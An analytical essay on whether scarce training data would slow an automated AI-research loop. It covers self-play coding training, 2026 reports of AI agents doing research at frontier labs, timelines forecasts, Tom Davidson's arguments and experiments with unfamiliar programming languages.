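| Success rate | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

This helps explain why a company may have a model attempt one task hundreds or thousands of times, as Patel reports, and why the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a success rate of at least 2–3% on new tasks. It also explains why RL on language models starts after pretraining, since a model with random parameters would essentially never produce a working program.

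AlphaZero could start from random play because its opponent was always as good as it was. One side sometimes won even when both played badly, and the games got harder as the program improved. A fixed set of programming problems doesn't adjust to the skill of the model being trained, so somebody has to keep supplying harder ones.

### A model that sets its own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, tried to give a language model the equivalent of a well-matched opponent. A single model both invents programming problems and solves them, and ordinary Python software checks the work. Each problem consists of a program, an input and the output that the program produces. The model has to work out whichever part is missing:

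- Given the program and the input, it predicts the output.
- Given the program and the output, it finds an input that would produce it.
- Given a short description and some inputs with their outputs, it writes the program, which then has to work on examples the model has not seen.

Before accepting a problem, the software runs the program to check that it works, avoids certain risky functions and gives the same output twice. The process began with a single program that returned its input unchanged.

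The model also earns a reward for inventing useful problems. If s is the share of its attempts at a problem that succeed, the reward for inventing it is

1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

Impossible or trivial problems therefore get no reward. Zhao and colleagues say they want problems of moderate difficulty, but this formula gives the highest reward to problems that the model can only just solve. A problem that the model solves in one attempt out of eight gets a reward of 0.875, while one that it solves half the time gets 0.5.

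The table shows average scores before and after this training, giving equal weight to three coding tests and six mathematics tests.

| Starting model | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3 billion parameters | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion parameters | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14 billion parameters | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |

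Although the models practised only on code, most of the improvement was in mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter Coder model's score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 in mathematics and from 56.6 to 61.6 in coding. Its overall average was higher than that of the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems, which scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 of them.

But that model still scored higher in mathematics, at 41.6, and another, trained on 484,000 mathematics and coding problems, scored 45.8. Alibaba's own instruction-following version of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 46.7 overall. It started from a slightly different model, but its score suggests that some of the gain came from bringing out abilities the model already had.

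The method also depended on how capable the model already was. On tests resembling the practice problems, the smallest model seemed to stop improving after about 200 training steps, while the two larger Qwen Coder models kept improving. Llama, which was much weaker at programming to begin with, gained less from this method than the 4.5 points it gained from training on human-selected mathematics problems. "Zero data" describes only the RL stage, since all these models had already been trained on a huge amount of human text and code.

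These were small models even in 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of where a frontier model would stop improving. But the experiment shows that a model can write and check its own problems in at least one field, and that larger models benefited more. That would remove one way human experts could limit the pace of self-improvement. The same approach could work in mathematics, where a proof checker can confirm a proof that no human has seen. AI found proofs of several famous conjectures in 2026.

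But the problems in Absolute Zero were all short programs that give the same answer every time they run. Zhao and colleagues excluded programs with random results because their answers are much harder to check.

### How AI research compares with chess

AI research largely meets the first of AlphaZero's conditions. Most of it takes place on computers, so an automated researcher can test a change to the learning method by running the changed program. It doesn't need the approximate simulator that a robot might need.

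The cost of each attempt is a much bigger problem. Even the first entry in the one-hour track of the NanoGPT Slowrun cost about $12. Running 44 million experiments like that, one for each of AlphaZero's chess games, would cost about $530 million, and they would test only tiny models. At $100,000 each, they would cost $4.4 trillion. An automated researcher would need far fewer, because it would already know a great deal about AI. But if one in ten attempts at a research task succeeds, it would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. Those would cost about $350 at $12 each, or $2.9 million at $100,000 each.

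RL can therefore fairly easily cover the parts of AI research that take little compute, such as fixing code, making a program run faster or improving a very small model. It is much harder to give a model thousands of attempts at a frontier-scale experiment.

The results are also less certain than in chess. A training run ends with a loss that can be measured without human judgment, but the loss varies with the random starting point, and a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. The loss also doesn't show whether the experiment was worth running, because a sensible idea can fail and a poor one can succeed by luck. Luck averages out over 44 million games, but a research group may finish only a few dozen large projects a year.

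A world model of research, which would predict the results of experiments, might reduce the number that need to be run. A scaling law is already a crude example, since it predicts the result of a training run before the run starts. A company could train a much richer model on the records of all its past experiments, including failed ones, much as Dreamer 4 learned from recorded play. Automated researchers would add to these records as they worked, at a speed that depended on their computers rather than on how fast people write.

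Such a model would probably be least reliable for the most original ideas. Dreamer 4's simulator did badly in a world that was absent from its training videos, and a model trained on past experiments could have the same trouble with a learning method unlike any before it. The automated researchers could check its predictions with real experiments, but they would need more of these for a very unfamiliar method, and a wrong prediction about such a method could make them miss a breakthrough.

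To teach a model research judgement, a company could copy AlphaStar's approach, first training the model to imitate experienced researchers and then letting it practise. But the practice would still lack an exact verifier, and the company would need good examples to imitate. AlphaStar had 971,000 complete matches, with every action recorded. Probably no one has comparable records of even a thousand research projects, which would have to include the ideas that researchers considered and decided not to try.

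## AI research by AI at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

By autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both handing much of their own research to AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a code editor. The companies did this without waiting for complete records of how researchers think. Like other frontier models, these agents need far more training data than humans do, so their results show whether systems that learn inefficiently can still do new research.

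### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern," meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

To estimate how often its agents succeed, OpenAI had another AI agent classify the outcomes of tasks that researchers had given them. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have taken, and left out those with an uncertain outcome. A November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), used an updated version of the method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents finished without human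 help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warns that some of the increase may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. The September report also left out uncertain outcomes, which could make the agents look more capable than they are, because the tasks that are hardest to assess often need the most research judgement.

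Still, the agents do better on long tasks than their success rate on shorter ones would suggest. If a longer task were two shorter ones in a row, each with an independent 46% chance of success, agents would finish 21% of the longer ones. They finished 35%. Either their mistakes don't accumulate that quickly, or researchers only give them long tasks that suit the agents.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks the share of the company's research and development that AI performs. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt, with a person supervising. The figure is based partly on Claude's own ratings.

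### Whether the weak areas are short of data

OpenAI's agents are much better at some jobs than others. Between 1 August and 18 October, they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the software that runs finished models for users.

A shortage of data doesn't explain this contrast very well. Programmers have published a lot of open-source code for serving models, while frontier companies keep most records of their training runs private. OpenAI may have trained its agents on its own records, which would make the comparison less clear. A simpler explanation is that working on serving code is harder than monitoring a training run. Monitoring mostly requires an agent to recognise familiar faults, whereas serving code has to be correct, run fast and fit into a large existing system.

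Missing data is a more plausible cause of AI's weakness in research judgement. In September, high-level planning still made up very little of what OpenAI's agents wrote. The researchers interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop." But choices of experiment are both rarely recorded and hard to check, so we can't tell how much of the weakness comes from missing examples and how much from having no reliable way to check the choices.

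AI's weakness at coming up with research ideas may be shrinking. The Rundown AI reports that interviewees attributed the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed to people, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

The research tasks that AI agents do badly will limit the whole process until agents get better at them. One reader of a model by Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, calculated that if researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and that work can't be sped up or skipped, then even instant coding can at most double the amount of useful code they produce. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concluded from early results on Epoch AI's InnovationEval that AI could not yet automate AI research and development.

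### Proofs by thousands of agents

Mathematics provides stronger evidence that these models can make discoveries. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

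In November, OpenAI said its model had proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). With that exponent, multiplying two very large n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations. Decades of earlier work had lowered the best known exponent from 3 to about 2.37. Many researchers expected the true value to be 2, so the model could hardly have copied its answer from its training data.

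A dispute over credit makes the Navier–Stokes result less clear evidence of originality. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

Running many copies of a model can make up for each copy's low chance of success. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they did 880,000 hours of work, or about 440 years for a person working 2,000 hours a year. If each agent had a one in 10,000 chance of finding the right approach, and their attempts were independent, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. Copies of one model tend to produce similar ideas, so the benefit is probably smaller.

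This strategy also needs a reliable way to find the one good attempt among thousands of bad ones, which a proof checker provides. OpenAI released other mathematical results on 6 October without a complete check. According to The Rundown AI, it withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. A proof checker catches errors of this kind, but it can't determine whether an idea for a new learning method is worth a large experiment.

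These proofs are also little evidence that AI can master a new field from only a few papers. Mathematicians have been writing about the equations of fluid flow since the nineteenth century, and about fast matrix multiplication for more than fifty years. The models had presumably been trained on much of this work, so the proofs show that a system with a huge amount of background knowledge can go beyond it.

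The agents may have done a little of the second thing too. Eighty-eight hours leaves little time to retrain a model, so they presumably built on new partial results by reading them in context. This is a modest reason to think that automated researchers could use methods they have just invented, at least when they can check each step.

### Algorithms, data and reinforcement learning

Automated researchers can test new algorithms on computers they already have, but they can't produce more human experience, so it matters which of these has driven recent progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of it to algorithms. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) reports Anthropic's pretraining losses publicly for the first time, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes them in detail. Most of the Claude models released in 2026,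 including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that amount in any one run. But he calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it.

This also suggests that Anthropic did not need an enormous amount of text. The formula in Epoch AI's forecast implies that a training run of 10^26 operations with the usual balance of model size and data would use about 18 trillion tokens, half as many as Alibaba used for Qwen 3. With five times as many tokens per parameter, the run would use about 41 trillion. Anthropic's totals are not public.

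Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, meaning that each year a developer needs only about a sixth as much computation to reach the same level of capability. But the word "algorithmic" can be misleading. Estimates like this compare progress with the growth of computing power, so both better learning methods and better selection of training text can raise them.

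In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the effect of better text from that of better recipes for building and training models. They collected the leading public recipes from 2019 to 2025 and public text collections from the same years. They then trained models on different combinations and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. With a budget of 10^19 operations, the newest text reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, and the newest recipe by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements were mostly independent.

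The improvement in data seems to have come from better text, not more of it. A well-balanced model with that budget needs only about 6 billion tokens, and the 2019 collection already had about 9 billion. Later developers extracted text from web pages more cleanly and trained programs to predict which pages would help a model most. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, points out that automated researchers could do this kind of work by trying different selections of text and measuring the results. Progress from data could therefore still accelerate without people writing anything new.

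Their models were very small, however. Patel and Han think careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well as good. They also say that better model designs helped mainly by making much larger training runs possible, a benefit that an experiment at a fixed small scale can't measure.

Neither part of their comparison covers RL, which has been responsible for much of the recent improvement. 机器之心 reports both pretraining loss and scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number:

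| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The companies measure loss on different text, so loss is only comparable between models from the same company. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss. It also beat GPT-4.5, which was better at predicting text. Reasoning models use RL to learn to think at length before answering. Epoch AI found that its index rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models came out, compared with 6 points a year for other models.

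Companies have partly replaced human text with practice tasks, and Anthropic now runs thousands of RL environments. But RL needs tasks and verifiers, so these gains don't show that companies no longer need data.

### Whether models need less data than before

None of these figures directly measures training sample efficiency. The clearest measurements come from experiments that fix the amount of data, such as the NanoGPT Slowrun, which achieved a 12.9-fold saving. These experiments show that researchers can improve sample efficiency in small models, but not how much frontier companies have improved it in their own models.

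Pretraining has been improving fast. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined 13 OpenAI models and found that their loss had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the preceding years. But larger models, more text, better text and better learning methods can all lower the loss. OpenAI also measured the loss on its own code, so training on more code might have lowered it by more than the models improved in general.

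*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) extended the Chinchilla scaling law to estimate separately how efficiently models use data and how efficiently they use parameters. If a new model needs half as many tokens as an old one, even a perfect estimate of this kind would not show whether the model learns better or the tokens are better.

Giving the learner credit for both yields a rough upper figure. Under the Chinchilla rule, the number of tokens grows with the square root of computation. The improvements Patel and Han measured reduce computation by a factor of 12 × 3.7, or about 44, so they reduce the tokens needed by a factor of about 6.7 over six years. The sixfold yearly gain from Ho and colleagues would reduce them by a factor of about 2.4 a year. At that faster rate, closing a 50,000-fold data gap would take about twelve years, or a little over one year if automated researchers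 made progress ten times as fast.

That calculation assumes that every saving is split evenly between model size and data, and that improvements don't get harder to find. RL makes the calculation even rougher, because a model can gain skill from practice without getting better at learning from text.

### The case for automated research in 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, thinks fast progress is now close. In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down a great deal. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

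This was a sudden change. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

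The forecasters changed their minds mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) describes, METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It found that the capability scores of Anthropic's models had risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, up from about 15 before, which is 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so the forecasters concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, about five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

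The same arithmetic gives 1.4 at the bottom of METR's interval and 2.4 at the top. Under different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, METR's estimate of the overall acceleration fell to as low as 1.1, in which case AI would add less than a tenth to the speed of progress. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the evidence that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. Other factors may have contributed, and nobody ran a controlled experiment.

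Reasoning models are a possible alternative explanation for the acceleration METR found at Anthropic, but their arrival doesn't explain it on its own, because the first one appeared a year earlier, in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found that three of four measures of AI progress had accelerated, and attributed this to reasoning models.

The forecast seems to me a reasonable response to surprising evidence, but a faster-rising score is not enough to support a confident date for full automation. Most of the tests behind that score have clear goals and checkable answers, and RL works best under those conditions. If there is too little data about research judgement, those scores could keep rising quickly while people still choose the experiments.

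## Tom Davidson's argument that data limits slow the loop without stopping it

Tom Davidson's September 2026 analysis for Forethought mostly concerns what happens after AI research is automated. He found no shortage of data that would stop self-improvement from accelerating, but he found two problems that would slow it. He would be surprised if they made self-improvement take more than twice as long.

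Davidson's argument depends on the difference between slow progress and progress that fails to speed up. In his example, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If data problems add 50% to each step, the steps take six months and one and a half months, so the second still takes only a quarter as long as the first. This argument works if data problems slow every step by about the same percentage, and most of the doubt about his conclusion concerns that assumption.

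### Quantity, quality and coverage

Davidson distinguishes three things a company's data might lack. Quantity means more data of a kind the company already has, such as more coding tasks of the same difficulty. Quality means data that teach the same skills to a higher standard, such as an expert's solution to a hard problem in place of a student's. Coverage means data about skills the existing data leave out. For example, a company might have thousands of finished financial models but no record of how anyone built them.

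Davidson does not expect the quantity of data to matter much inside the loop. Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion assume that researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation and less data, and the experiments can reuse the same text. With hardware roughly fixed, datasets couldn't grow a hundredfold anyway. A very fast loop would probably need smaller training runs that finish sooner. By the Chinchilla rule of thumb, a run with a quarter of the computation needs half as many tokens, so the demand for text might fall.

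Quality and coverage are harder, but the company has an advantage here that it lacks in other industries, because the work it wants to automate happens on its own computers. It can see where its agents fail, then have them write demonstrations, tests and practice tasks aimed at those failures. Human experts can help with this until fairly late. Davidson still thinks one coverage problem and one quality problem would remain.

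### Techniques that nobody has written about

Davidson calls the coverage problem the "paradigm tax." He counts the loop as starting when a company would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. Together, the two would do far more than either alone. In a footnote to the Forethought article, he guesses that they might supply ten times as much intellectual work as the people alone, which would make software progress about three times as fast and overall AI progress about twice as fast.

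At that point, AI's greater number of copies, speed and knowledge would let it match people overall, even though it would probably still need more data to learn a new skill. It would have learned current methods, such as the transformer (the network design behind most language models), from millions of human-written tutorials, forum answers and programs.

If AI then invented something as important as the transformer, it might fall below human researchers at using its own invention.

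The company could have the AI write up its discovery and add the paper to the next model's training data. Davidson thinks a handful of papers would achieve little, because a data-hungry learner needs to see an idea used in many different settings. The AI would have to generate many varied examples, or the company would have to improve the learning algorithm or in-context learning. All of these take time and computation. The company could avoid this work by staying with methods its models already understand, but then it would miss some of the best ones.

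Davidson gives two accounts of how long this slowdown would last. In his summary, the slowdown recurs at about the same size because each new method arrives without any human writing about it. Later he says the problem ends once AI can master undocumented methods. Progress could accelerate under either account.

Davidson expects AI to eventually become better than people at learning new methods, because thousands of copies of a model could practise a method at the same time. Together they could gain ten years' experience with a technique invented last month, which no person could do.

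### Data better than the best human work

The quality problem concerns what Davidson calls the "human-quality ceiling," which is roughly the best data that a company can easily get from experts or their work. Such data might be a recording of a skilled researcher designing an experiment, or a task in which a model must rebuild a complex piece of software.

Below the ceiling, a company can improve its data by filtering out poor text or by hiring more skilled people to produce it. Davidson cites reports that OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. Above the ceiling, nobody has better data to sell, so AI has to make it, for instance by working on a problem for a long time and then training the next model to give the same answer quickly. AlphaZero learned from its own search in much the same way.

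Davidson thinks this will work, but more slowly. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, and experts already build practice tasks they could not complete themselves. So he expects progress to slow once, when the data pass the ceiling, and then to accelerate again from a lower speed.

He acknowledges that the effect may be small. In many fields, training data have been getting closer to expert quality for years, and if progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the ceiling may not matter much. The recent acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic is consistent with this, though mainly for work with checkable answers, where AI can most easily produce better data than people can.

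Progress could even accelerate more than the historical trend suggests once data pass the ceiling. This would happen if data become gradually harder to improve as they approach it. The historical rate of progress would then already include a slowdown that gets a little worse each year, and above the ceiling the slowdown would stop getting worse. Davidson finds this less likely, because collecting good data that already exist seems quite different from making them from nothing.

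Davidson treats the ceiling as a single event, which seems too simple to me. A company will pass it at different times for different skills, and AI has already passed it in parts of mathematics. It will probably pass it much later in research judgement, where checking a choice can be as hard as making it. The slowdown would then come in several parts, and the worst would affect research judgement, the skill the loop most needs.

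### Why a constant handicap allows acceleration

Models of the loop usually include a parameter, r, which is the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. "Software" here means how efficiently AI uses computing power, so when it doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. In the simplest model, this doubles the rate of research.

Ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of software takes more effort than the last. For software to double once, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But there are now twice as many researchers. The time for each doubling, as a multiple of the time for the last, is therefore

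2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Progress accelerates only when r is above 1. If r is 1, the extra researchers exactly offset the extra difficulty, and every doubling takes the same time. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, and if r is 0.5, each takes twice as long.

The table shows an invented example in which the first doubling would take six months without any data problem and each later doubling would take 0.8 times as long as the one before, which corresponds to an r of about 1.47. The growing handicap starts at zero and then multiplies the time by a further factor of 1.3 at each step. The shrinking handicap starts at 50% and halves at each step.

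| Doubling | No handicap (months) | Constant 50% handicap | Growing handicap | Shrinking handicap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| Total | 20.2 | 30.3 | 32.5 | 25.1 |

With the constant handicap, five doublings take 30 months instead of 20, but each still takes 20% less time than the last. With the growing handicap, which increases by 30% per step, each doubling takes 4% longer than the last, because 0.8 × 1.3 is 1.04. Doublings speed up in this example only if the handicap grows by less than 25% per step, since 0.8 × 1.25 is 1.

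After five doublings, the constant and growing handicaps have added similar amounts of time, and both totals are well under twice the original 20 months. After ten doublings, the total is 40 months with the constant handicap and 72 months with the growing one. Davidson could therefore be right that data problems would less than double the length of the loop over some range and still be wrong that progress would accelerate.

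### Whether the handicap could grow

The handicap might grow because missing knowledge builds up. The fifth method that AI invents may depend on the previous four, and no person will have written about any of them. Suppose that after each doubling, human writing covers 20% less of what a researcher needs to know, and that research time is inversely proportional to this coverage. The handicap would then grow by 25% with each doubling, just enough to cancel the acceleration in the example.

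But AI would also produce its own material. By the time it reached the fifth method, it would have code, notes and experimental results from using the first four. If the company does the work needed to learn each method properly, that knowledge will help with the next one. The disadvantage of having less relevant human writing is also limited, because it stops growing once none of the writing is relevant. If researchers can still make progress at that point, Davidson's argument applies again.

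The exception would be if the methods themselves became harder to learn. Estimates of r already account for ideas getting harder to find, but they are based on the record of human researchers, who can learn from a few examples. An AI that needs many examples might have more trouble with a difficult new idea than those researchers did. In that case, the historical estimates of r would be too high for AI.

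The computation needed to make superhuman data could grow too. When software doubles in efficiency, the same amount of thinking takes half as much computation. If better demonstrations need twice as much thinking at each step, the computation needed to make them stays level, but if they need four times as much, it doubles. Davidson doesn't estimate how much more thinking they need, and he bases his claim that the difficulty is about the same at each step on symmetry rather than measurement.

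A commenter on the Forethought newsletter raised a more serious objection. Good judgement about research goes out of date as the field moves, so researchers have to keep acquiring it from limited experience. The commenter therefore thinks there is a good chance an accelerating loop is difficult or impossible until AI is about as sample-efficient as people.

Davidson partly anticipates this. He says that AI systems working alone could compensate for a weak skill by checking, testing and thinking at great length, and that in practice the company would leave such work to people for a while. This answer is reasonable where a test can reveal the mistake, but less convincing for a research direction that produces positive results for months before leading nowhere, since no quick test would reveal the problem.

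### Programming languages that models hardly know

Experiments with obscure programming languages provide some evidence about how hard it is for AI to learn undocumented methods. Researchers can set the same problem in a language with billions of lines of public code and in one with almost none, to vary how familiar the language is.

Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, gave five frontier models 80 short problems to solve in five deliberately strange programming languages. In one, called Shakespeare, a program is written as the script of a play. Each problem came with the language's documentation. The best model solved every problem in Python or JavaScript, but none solved more than 11.2% in any of the strange languages, even with up to five rounds of corrections. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the average score by only 0.8 percentage points.

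This looked like a very heavy paradigm tax. Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) repeated the test in four of the languages with agents that could save files and run unlimited trial programs. The table compares the results for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting.

| Language | Public projects tagged on GitHub | One answer, with documentation | Agent with tools |
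|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 2.5% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% |

Most of the apparent handicap came from making the model answer without a chance to experiment. Weaker agents still struggled. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 24.7% and Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3%, although all three scored between 73% and 80% on SWE-bench Verified, which uses familiar languages. Unfamiliarity barely hurt the strongest agent but greatly hurt the weaker ones, which suggests that the handicap could shrink quickly as models improve.

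The agents often succeeded by avoiding the new language. Brainfuck has only eight commands, and writing it by hand means keeping track of a long row of numbered cells. The best agents instead wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck. When Sharma and colleagues banned this, GPT-5.4 fell from solving 79 of the 80 Brainfuck problems to 29, and Opus 4.6 fell from 64 to 27. Automated researchers could handle many inventions the same way, by using familiar tools to produce the unfamiliar work. This would not help with a method that doesn't translate well into older ideas.

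The study also tested whether a strong agent could pass on what it had learned. The researchers gave weaker agents either written advice based mainly on Opus 4.6's approach or that advice plus a small library of working Python code. The library contained no solutions to the test problems.

| Agent | Brainfuck problems solved alone | With written advice | With advice and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
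| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The advice made almost no difference, which gives some support to Davidson's view that a write-up is not enough. But two of the three agents improved enormously with only a small library, far smaller than the millions of examples he mentions. If the results carry over to research methods, an AI that invents a method could help its successors a lot by leaving them good tools.

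### New languages and more distant ones

A language designed for ordinary use may be a better guide. In *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested models on Cangjie, a general-purpose language that Huawei released in June 2024. Given only a description of each problem, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote correct programs for 3% of problems, Qwen3-Max for 8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 45%. When the models could search the documentation and run code, with at most 15 steps per problem, they reached 63%, 74% and 82%. Qwen3-Max's score fell to 54% when it could not run code.

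Shen and colleagues also found that these agents beat the 35% scored by a model trained specifically on Cangjie. This shows that a capable general model can become fairly good at a new language without thousands of human examples. The comparison does not establish that reading a manual works better than training, because the trained model had only 6.7 billion parameters.

Models can also help produce the missing examples. In *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, models wrote solutions, people checked them, and the correct ones went into later prompts. A few similar examples produced large improvements. *Unseen-Codebases-Domain Data Synthesis and Training Based on Code Graphs* (2026) describes how to generate training data for a new body of software from its source code alone. Automated researchers would have the source code of whatever they invented, so they could use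 either approach.

The penalty seems to be larger for less familiar tasks. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested models on FORM, a language for manipulating long algebraic expressions. Without documentation, no model wrote a valid program for either of two sets of tasks that relied on FORM's own idioms. On a third set, which was closer to ordinary symbolic programming, the best model completed 47% of the tasks.

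Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, tested a much larger gap between training data and task. They trained models only on text from before 1931, when there were no digital computers, then showed them examples of Python programs and asked for new ones. Even with 100 attempts at each problem, the models produced only one-line programs and small changes to the examples. One model turned a program that encodes a cipher into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Results improved slowly as the models got larger. The largest model had 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of often badly scanned text, so a frontier-sized model with the same cutoff might do much better.

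In these experiments, the handicap falls as models become more capable and rises with distance from their training data. Inside the loop, models would become more capable while their work moved further from that data. For methods that AI can test quickly, the results suggest that the handicap would shrink, since the strongest agent of early 2026 had already nearly eliminated it for four very odd programming languages. They provide little evidence about research judgement, which has nothing like an interpreter to report errors within seconds.

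### Progress that needs larger training runs

Davidson worries less about missing human knowledge than about the fact that some improvements in AI software work better, or only work at all, when companies train with more computation and data. Training runs grew quickly in the past, so the measured rate of software progress includes gains from these improvements. If progress would have been half as fast with training computation held constant, the right value of r for a software intelligence explosion is half the historical one.

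That could easily turn acceleration into slowdown. In the worked example, r would fall from 1.47 to about 0.74. Each doubling would then take 28% longer than the last, instead of 20% less time. If the first doubling still took six months, five doublings would take 52 months in total. Davidson says this could very plausibly prevent a software intelligence explosion.

Davidson counts this limit as one of computation, because it comes from the fixed hardware and would remain even with unlimited data. That is correct, but the two kinds of limit are hard to separate in practice, because a company would use computation to make up for missing data. His estimate that data problems are fairly minor therefore depends on how much computation the company can spare.

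Researchers at Epoch AI doubt that anyone can yet say whether r is above 1. Their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models are all above 1, but the ranges are wide and include values below 1. To measure research effort, they counted published papers in each field, which misses ideas that come from other fields.

They also tried a different approach, using the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing. They put the continuous growth rate of software efficiency at about 1.1 a year, of research computing at 1.3 and of staff at 0.85, and gave computing about two-thirds of the weight. This gives

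r ≈ 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

None of this accounts for fixed hardware. If the number of AI researchers increases while the computing power for their experiments stays the same, only the labour part of research effort grows. With these weights, that cuts the effective r to about a third, which would put all of the group's estimates below 1. But the weights are based on companies' current spending on computing and staff, and researchers disagree about how much extra thinking can replace experiments.

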